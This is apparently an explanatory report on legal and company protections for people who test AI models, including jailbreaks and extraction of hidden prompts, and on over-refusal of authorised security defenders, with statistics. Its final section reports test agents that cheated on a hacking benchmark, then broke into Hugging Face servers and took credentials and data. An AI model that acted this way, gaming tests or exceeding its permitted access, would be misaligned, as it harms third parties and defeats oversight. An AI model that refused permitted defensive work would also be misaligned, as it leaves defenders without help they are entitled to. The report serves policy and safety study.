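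Research continued anyway. Much of it used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test on their own computers, or OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. According to the researchers' informal discussions, some testers chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, so they cannot tell from it how much research the rules prevented.

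### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Their proposal has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue anyone who followed its rules for testing and reporting. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

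This would not reopen a closed account, so under the technical safe harbour the company would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers to get these protections. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold malicious software he got from a chatbot would have broken the rules and could not rely on the promise. Longpre and colleagues also cite an argument from an earlier proposal for social media research that a safe harbour would enable no more malicious use than having none.

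This answer works well for lawsuits, which happen afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut a user off while he is still typing. If it waits to see whether he reports what he found, he may already have the software. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from abusers is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, though they think it is manageable.

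One proposal is for universities or non-profit groups to vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the AI company could trace misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

Vetting makes it harder for abusers to get in, but it favours people with institutions behind them. The British plan to protect only accredited researchers has a similar drawback. A hobbyist who finds a serious flaw by accident would have to rely on an appeal, and might spend weeks without an account. It would make sense for companies to offer vetting for the most dangerous tests and appeals for everything else.

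### What the US Copyright Office decided

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans bypassing access controls, including those on computer programs. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for one to let people study bias in generative AI models.

Several groups wanted a wider exemption. The Hacking Policy Council's memorandum *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the council and a group of academics supported an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, "not limited to security or safety". It would have covered a range of tests, including those for discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Opponents included an association of app developers and the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the request was far too broad and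 might even cover disc players that contained some AI.

In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption. It thought the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but saw no need for an exemption because section 1201 probably did not forbid the four techniques it considered.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban logs in with a valid password, so she does not bypass the login system. Most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system itself would be different.

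**Avoiding rate limits.** A program that waits longer after each error message is designed to stay within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write one. The office also thought that spreading requests over several internet addresses was probably not circumvention, though it had little evidence on the question.

**Jailbreak prompts.** The office did not think that a model's filters, hidden instructions or training controlled access in the sense section 1201 requires, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" would get through. It also saw no sign that a system processes jailbreak prompts differently from other prompts.

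**Fine-tuning** is training a model further on new examples. It can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. The office took this as a sign that the earlier training was not an effective control on access.

The treatment of jailbreaks fits poorly with Kilovaty's view that a chatbot's restrictions are like closed gates. The CFAA is a different law, but under both laws someone has to decide whether persuading a model to answer counts as getting past a barrier.

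The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. It thought a researcher would be circumventing a technical control if she used a jailbreak prompt to extract hidden instructions that a model's makers had trained it not to reveal. This distinction is reasonable because hidden instructions, unlike most forbidden text, exist before the researcher asks for them.

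The U.S. Copyright Office was also not convinced that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One study left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. Southen opened two more Midjourney accounts and finished his project. In both cases the problem came from the company's control of its service, which an exemption would not have changed. The office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own point that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

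NTIA gave more weight to academics who said that the law deterred them. Those academics may well be right, since projects that are never started leave little evidence. But the applicants had to prove their case, and they named no project abandoned because of section 1201. The Copyright Office also feared that an exemption would imply that similar research it didn't cover was illegal.

The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing from the Hacking Policy Council's perspective, told AI testers they had "cause to celebrate" because anyone threatened under section 1201 could now cite the office's reasoning. It also warned that this reasoning was not an exemption. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably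 remains illegal, and the CFAA still applies.

A court could also disagree with the office. In Reddit's case against SerpApi, the court treated tests that tell humans from bots as access controls, which suggests that some judges may take a stricter view of filters.

### Why research on bias is less protected

Security researchers already had their own exemption from section 1201, and nobody opposed its renewal in 2024, according to the final rule on govinfo. NTIA asked the Copyright Office to interpret the exemption to cover at least some research on bias, arguing that a discriminatory answer could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability".

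The office declined because nobody had formally asked to expand the security exemption and the evidence about AI concerned a different kind of research. The exemption also requires researchers to work on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner, so a broader reading would not have helped people who test a company's online chatbot against the company's wishes.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy also concerns security research. Suppose one researcher finds that a hospital's chatbot reveals staff passwords, and another finds that it recommends weaker painkillers to women than to men with the same symptoms. The first has clearly found a security flaw, while the second may have found a more harmful problem but would have to argue that it is a security flaw.

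She may also need less protection, because she can find the bias by asking ordinary questions, without bypassing anything. But if she has to send thousands of them with an automated tool, she may break the hospital's terms of use. If she uses a jailbreak to see how the model behaves without its safeguards, the same doubts about the CFAA apply again.

Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy around the proposed research". IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her as adding that the research was outside section 1201. The office suggested that Congress might want to act.

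### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

Companies can fill some of this gap without waiting for Congress. For years HackerOne has offered its customers a standard safe harbour for security research, and in January 2026 it introduced a separate one for good-faith AI research. The new one covers probing a model's behaviour, finding unintended outputs, getting past safety measures and testing robustness. HackerOne says good-faith AI research deserves broad protection even when it is not traditional security research, so a study of biased answers could qualify.

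An organisation that adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbour declares that good-faith research on its systems is authorised, and promises not to take legal action over that research. HackerOne's older safe harbour is on by default for new customers, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. To switch it off later, they have to ask HackerOne.

Adopting it does not change which systems are open to testing. If the pharmacy lists its website but not its chatbot, the badge on its page does not protect a researcher who attacks the chatbot.

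HackerOne also sets out three principles for a good safe harbour. First, it should protect research automatically, including work a researcher did before accepting any terms. Second, the company should not be the only judge of good faith, and if the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. Third, the company may not withdraw protection because of a later disagreement, though someone who clearly acted in bad faith was never protected.

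The principle about judging good faith only partly answers the complaint about Meta's and Anthropic's policies in 2024. Accepted practice is a good guide to whether someone should have copied a customer database, but AI testers have had much less time to develop customs, so it is a poor guide to how many hateful messages a researcher may get a chatbot to write before she has proved her point. HackerOne does not describe an independent arbitrator to settle such a dispute.

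HackerOne lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service among the organisations that offer a safe harbour. It does not name any that have adopted the AI version, so a researcher has to check each organisation's page for the badge.

The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on another company's model, that company has promised nothing and may close the researcher's account. HackerOne told the Copyright Office about the opposite problem, that a model's developer may welcome testing while the businesses that use the model do not. The customers whose data a tester sees have not agreed to anything either.

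A company cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge a researcher. Longpre and colleagues say that safe harbours protect researchers from civil liability, not criminal liability. A safe harbour may still help a little in a prosecution under the CFAA, where guilt depends mostly on permission, because a public statement that the research was authorised would be good evidence for the defence. It would not help if the material the researcher made was itself illegal. HackerOne's explanation concentrates on legal action and does not mention suspended accounts, the problem that prompted the technical safe harbour.

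Organisations have their own reasons to adopt it. HackerOne suggests that declaring research authorised may help to distinguish it from a data breach that the organisation must report under privacy law. This is convenient for the organisation, but a patient might still want to know that a researcher had read her prescription, even if the researcher acted in good faith.

### What 264 companies accept

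A tester also needs to know whether a company wants her report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched the companies' websites and the main platforms for bug bounties, which are programmes that pay people for reporting flaws.

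Of the companies studied, 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40 per cent ran bug bounties, and about 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them. Most of the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

Of those 48 companies, 67 per cent had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of the other companies with a policy or contact address. In all, roughly 54 of the 264 companies had one, or about one in five. Companies that mentioned AI had more thorough policies in general, and some of their clauses may cover only ordinary security research, so the difference does not show that thinking about AI makes companies more generous to testers.

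The policies most often accepted reports about familiar kinds of harm. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the other problems they mentioned.

| Problem | Policies accepting reports | Policies excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
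| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The companies had practical reasons for the exclusions. Google explained that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. Five companies excluded problems that testers could not reproduce. Amazon said some problems had no clear effect on the security of its applications.

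These are sensible reasons not to pay for a report, but weaker reasons not to want it at all. Rewarding everyone who got a chatbot to say something false could cost a company too much. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents involving 47 of the companies. They found that most incidents concerned the content that systems produced, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. The incidents may exaggerate this mismatch, because journalists are more likely to write about an offensive answer than a stolen model.

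The policies were changing quickly. The first change to mention AI came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The researchers counted 205 changes between then and 2025, and at least twenty companies revised their rules on AI in 2024. Of 33 bug bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

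### Where to send a report

Even a company that welcomes reports may be hard to reach. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the experts were security researchers, who tried early versions of a new reporting form by submitting real flaws they had already found.

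Only three of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who found a trick that worked on several companies' models usually had to fill in a separate form for each company, because there was little evidence that developers passed reports to their competitors.

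FLARE-AI is a form designed to reduce this work. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. Early questions cover whether the flaw has hurt anyone and whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. It suggests where to send the report and can deliver it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The researcher can also download the report and send it herself. The form does not store reports by default, which matters because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers.

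One of the opening questions is about sexual images of children, real or artificial. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, because the law may impose strict liability, meaning guilt does not depend on intent. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept these reports and directs people to the proper authorities. Few of the existing systems gave any guidance on this. A company's safe harbour is not enough to protect even a well-meaning tester in these cases. Longpre and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments issue clear rules.

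Several organisations have agreed to receive reports through the form, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to design it. But the researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A shorter form may help people who have decided to report a flaw, but it will do less for those who fear losing their accounts.

### The seven developers since 2024

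The next table shows how the seven developers treated outside testers. The middle column comes from the March 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues. The right-hand column adds any later findings about each developer's channels by Piao and colleagues and the FLARE-AI researchers.

| Developer | Safe harbour in March 2024 | Reports from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, plus academic research on model safety | Separate forms for security flaws and harmful content (2026) |
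| Google | Security | Three of four types of prompt attack; other channels for content violations (2026) |
| Anthropic | Security; Anthropic alone judged good faith | Security flaws and concerns about model safety (2025); allows anonymous reports (2026) |
| Meta | Security; Meta alone judged good faith | AI flaws, but not those that testers cannot reproduce consistently (2025) |
| Cohere | Yes | No bug bounty (2024) |
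| Inflection | None | No bug bounty (2024) |
| Midjourney | None | No bug bounty (2024) |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, so the campaign had at least one early success. Anthropic told researchers that it would "actively seek" reports about the safety of its models. But a company can invite reports without promising to keep the reporter's account open, so testers should look for both an invitation and that promise.

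### Proposed laws

American states have been passing laws on advanced AI but have paid little attention to the people who test it. In August 2026, Disclose.io, which promotes standard safe harbours, examined ten measures from seven states for such protections (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026). Four of the measures had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

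The measures require large developers to take steps such as assessing catastrophic risks, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

Disclose.io worries about an indirect effect of measures that require developers to plan for cyberattacks. A Michigan bill includes any attack "assisted by a foundation model" (a general-purpose model that others can build on), which does not distinguish a criminal from a penetration tester with a signed contract. A developer that has to show it is reducing this risk may find it easier to refuse to help either.

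The measures apply only to disasters, typically those causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, including abilities that testers need. It presents this as an inference, and notes that AI companies were already refusing requests for help with attacks before anyone drafted these bills. Showing that the laws had made matters worse would require evidence that refusals increased after the laws took effect.

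Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. A test with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, even if it crashes the server. This keeps authorised tests out of the risks that developers have to plan for, but the law still lets developers refuse to help with them. It also doesn't protect a researcher who tests a chatbot without permission.

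The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the authorities a detailed description of their adversarial testing, including any done by outsiders. It also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These duties may encourage developers to hire outside testers. However, the duty to describe tests doesn't promise testers any protection, and it is of little help to those who test a system without the developer's invitation.

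The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of rulemaking on exemptions from section 1201. It took petitions until 24 August 2026 and issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Any exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

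## How AI companies judge the intent behind security requests

Security workers ask AI models for help testing and defending other systems, and the company that runs the model has to decide whom to help. Suppose a penetration tester and a thief both ask a chatbot for a program that exploits a published flaw in the software behind a pharmacy's website. Their requests may be identical, even though the pharmacy has hired the tester to check that its repair works and the thief wants the prescriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or planning to attack it.

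A company can guess the purpose from the wording, judge what the answer would let anyone do, or find out who is asking.

| Method | What the company looks at | How it decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading intent | The wording, including what users say about themselves | Refuses requests that sound like an attack | Attackers and defenders use the same words, and anyone can claim to be honest |
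| Judging content | What the answer would contribute to an attack or a defence | Weighs the possible harm against the value to defenders | The hired tester and the thief get the same answer |
| Checking identity | Documents, employer and record of security work | Refuses less to people it has approved | An approved person may mean harm, and an honest one may not qualify |

### Reading intent from the request

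*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. The researchers gave three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The competition allowed the students to do this work, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

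The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5 per cent, and Llama least, at 6.6 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the wording.

| Wording of the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| No attack term | 11.2% |
| An attack term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| No statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
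| An attack term and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

Students who said they had permission were therefore more likely to be refused. When the researchers removed that statement from the requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, which suggests the statement caused some of the refusals. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently a second time, and the researchers do not report resending the original requests unchanged.

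Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Mentioning permission may signal that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make false ones. Anyone can type a claim of permission. If attackers do so more often than testers, it is reasonable for a model to treat the claim as grounds for suspicion. The competition can't show whether they do, because its sample included no attackers.

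Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to harden a system (make it more difficult to attack) and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs.

These figures are probably too high. A program counted the refusals by searching for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", so it could count a full answer that included a warning as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, the program counted 50 per cent as refusals, while human judges counted 35 per cent. Answers about exploits probably carry more warnings than answers about firewalls, which would exaggerate the effect of attack terms.

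The 50 per cent refusal rate for requests containing both an attack term and a statement of authorisation is the most striking figure in the table, but also the weakest, because the published rates imply only about five refusals out of ten such requests. The requests with attack terms were also different from those without, and may have asked for riskier things, although the abstract describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning.

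The researchers also tested whether the models were reacting to a list of forbidden words. They trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and another to predict them from attack terms and statements of authorisation alone. Given one refused request and one answered request, the program using meaning would pick out the refused one about 83 per cent of the time and the program using words about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in meaning, whether or not they contained particular words. This is more sophisticated than using a word list, but it doesn't help defenders whose job is to understand attacks.

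Newer models may do better or worse, but the study is still good evidence that a model can misjudge people who have permission and a good purpose, even when they say so.

### Why most refusals hit honest people

A filter can catch most attackers even when most of the people it refuses are honest. Suppose a company receives 1,000 security requests, each from a different person. Ten are malicious and 990 are honest. The company's filter refuses 9 of the malicious requests and 99 of the honest ones.

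The company has then refused 108 requests, of which 9, or about 8 per cent, came from attackers. The other 99 came from honest people. The filter classifies nine in ten people in each group correctly, but honest people outnumber attackers 99 to 1, so it wrongly refuses more honest people than it catches attackers. If it wrongly refused only 1 per cent of honest requests, or about ten, nearly half of its refusals would stop an attacker.

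The filter may be worth having even if only 8 per cent of the people it refuses are attackers. At that rate it refuses 11 defenders for each attacker it stops, which is justified if helping an attacker does more than 11 times as much harm as refusing a defender. That is easier to believe when the defender is a student who can look the answer up than when she is trying to get an intruder out of a hospital's network.

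Refusing an attacker does not always stop the attack. If six of the nine refused attackers get what they want from another company's model, the filter has prevented only three attacks and has refused 33 honest requests for each one.

### Judging what the answer would do

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose ignoring what users say about their purpose. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. They asked security experts to write benign, malicious and ambiguous requests, and then to look for pairs that their ratings treated alike but that a sensible policy might treat differently. They added or redefined properties until they found no more obvious examples, and ended up with five:

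- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- **Offensive risk** is how likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant harm.
- **Technical complexity** is how much expertise the answer shows, from a novice's to that of someone with ten years' experience.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people ask for this sort of thing.

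How much a model contributes to an attack depends on the task. Checking a program for typing errors contributes nothing, and checking it for security flaws contributes a little. Writing a program to exploit those flaws is most of the technical work. If the model also finds vulnerable computers and attacks them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack.

The complexity of a security request is a reason both for and against answering it. An answer that takes ten years' experience to write could help an incompetent thief a great deal, but it could also help a small charity that can't afford an expert.

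In one of their examples, the model has the login details for a company's cloud storage, and the user asks it to find and download every file whose name suggests passwords or keys, then erase the past day's activity logs. The experts rated the model's contribution as meaningful because it would carry out the main steps of a theft. They rated the risk as medium, since stolen passwords can open other systems, and the complexity as fairly low. They saw limited defensive benefit and thought honest users would seldom ask for this, because defenders rarely need to collect passwords from everywhere and then delete the logs.

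Whether a company allows the request depends on these ratings and on how much risk the company accepts. The strictest of three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses this one. The most permissive allows some requests with the same contribution and risk ratings, but all the published examples of these had at least moderate defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues recommend none of the three policies and say the strictest would certainly block useful work.

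Three leading models agreed to the cloud storage request but refused another that asked for the same actions after a different preamble. A company that judged requests only by the actions they asked for would treat the two alike. That approach avoids rewarding people for a good story, but it goes too far if it means ignoring a user who says he is stealing the files. An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a denial, because a thief has good reason to claim to be honest, while an honest person has little reason to claim to be a thief.

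The framework can also separate requests that older systems for classifying attacks group together. For example, standard lists of attack techniques put making a program start automatically on a Windows computer in the same category as doing so on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request low-risk because administrators often need to do this and antivirus software is likely to catch abuse. The Cisco request was riskier, rarer and harder to carry out.

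The framework depends heavily on judgement. Even experienced people disagreed about some ratings, and Linder and colleagues say that expected frequency is highly subjective and should probably come from data. They have not built a program that assigns the ratings, or tested whether the framework would stop more attackers or refuse fewer defenders than existing filters. The framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss danger that builds up over a long session. They recommend combining it with monitoring of whole sessions.

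The expected frequency of a request also makes intent relevant again. A request that honest people almost never make is more likely to come from someone dishonest, as acknowledged in the framework, though some legitimate jobs are rare too.

If an AI company judges requests by content alone, the tester and the thief who both want to exploit the pharmacy's software get the same answer. This approach ignores their motives, as Scanlon's view of permissibility does, but it also ignores the tester's contract with the pharmacy, which Scanlon would count as a good reason to let him go ahead. The AI company can take the contract into account only by finding out something about the person asking.

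### Checking who is asking

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Users who prove their identity and pass a review get fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the programme's April expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models responded in May to requests for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The model refused ordinary users and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, but it gave verified defenders the demonstration. If a defender then asked it to try the demonstration on a live website, it refused, though a special model for a smaller group of approved users would do it. OpenAI considered both who was asking and what they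 asked for, and required more trust for riskier requests.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can use, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue approval made almost no difference for these requests, but OpenAI intended it for other work, such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins.

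By late November, only users with Red access got fewer refusals from OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals could no longer apply for that access. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same safeguards on those models as users with no approval, though OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception.

Everyone in the programme must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. It forbids compromising computer systems, which includes work that could serve either attack or defence when it is done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Any one of these conditions is enough, so a tester with a valid contract breaks the policy if he means harm. In that respect the policy is stricter than the CFAA's main rule on access after *Van Buren*. Under both, a good motive does not make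 up for missing permission, so the student who read ten strangers' orders to warn the pharmacy would not have been allowed to use the programme to do it.

Anthropic had three levels of access in early December, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and is for organisations only. An in-house team has to show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, involves a review with the US government.

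Asking about approval for each test is sensible because permission, unlike intent in most cases, leaves documents behind. Anthropic also bans "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level, but this rule will not catch people who hide their intent.

Google offers less to individuals. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program in September with more than 650 partners, beginning with governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may use the models for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees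 use the models.

### What a verified name proves

A company can confirm someone's identity without learning what he plans to do. Van Buren, the sergeant who took money to run a search, had a valid login, and his employer knew who he was. A penetration tester who intends to sell a flaw he finds would also pass an identity check.

Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that the company verifies 590 of the 990 honest people and one of the ten attackers, and stops filtering their requests. That leaves 400 honest requests and nine malicious ones to filter. If the filter is as accurate as before, it refuses 40 honest people instead of 99, but about two attackers get through instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage the verified attacker can do with a model that now rarely refuses him.

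Verification does make misuse riskier for him, because the company knows whom to ban or report, but to catch him it also has to see what he does. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models where it could not see the user, the setting or the purpose of a request. Even with monitoring, a theft and an authorised test can still look alike, but a long record of someone's work usually reveals more than a single sentence does.

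Honest people may also fail to qualify. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region, and that its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI withdrew access from some verified individuals after finding a technical error in its checks. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

Anthropic may turn down an organisation for reasons unrelated to the applicant's honesty. In October, it said that it considers the legal environment in which an organisation works, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns about where a powerful tool might end up are reasonable, but they may count against a researcher who needs to defend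 journalists' phones in a country with an intrusive government, a circumstance she can't control.

The programmes seem to favour people with a visible career. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals favoured people with published work tied to a particular organisation. That impression comes from a few early cases, but if it is right, the competition students would have been at a disadvantage even though they had permission for everything they did. In April, Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but any company that gives some defenders a better tool than others is doing so to some extent.

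The case for limiting the most dangerous tools to organisations is still fairly strong, because an organisation can supervise its staff and usually has more to lose than an individual. The case is weaker for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic sensibly lets open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, and it aims to answer them within two days.

### Hugging Face's choice of model

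In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by an AI agent. Its staff wanted models to read more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they began with leading models hosted by other companies. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

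The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. With GLM-5.2, the staff reconstructed the attack in hours, and they estimated that this would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company.

People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought the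 episode was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting security.

Hugging Face was more careful in its own statement, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Delangue's company earns its money from open models, so he has an interest in recommending them, but the advice about keeping passwords in-house would be good even if no hosted model had refused to help.

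Sacks's conclusion goes further than the incident supports. Hugging Face needed help reading the records of an attack, and a company could allow that without allowing help with carrying one out. The availability of GLM-5.2 weakens the case for refusing help that an attacker could get from it anyway, but not for refusing help that only a stronger model can give.

OpenAI had been offering verified defenders help with malware analysis for months before the incident, but Hugging Face was not yet in the programme when it needed that help. OpenAI added it afterwards (OpenAI, 2026). SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports the view of Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, that no leading provider offered a verified path for people responding to incidents, but the existence of OpenAI's programme makes that claim too strong.

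## When an AI agent breaks in without malice

The intruder in Hugging Face's logs was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to break into another company. The student with the pharmacy's chatbot, the hospital porter and Robert Morris all chose their actions, so people could argue about their intent. In this case it isn't obvious whose intent to ask about.

### Looking for the answers

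OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI used to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The tasks were very hard, and some may have had no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198.

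Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Over several days in July 2026, they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took login credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

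The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already gotten the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether the solver exploited the intended flaw. They kept going to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible. It locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, delayed its largest training runs, and now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning during such tests.

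### Other companies' disclosures

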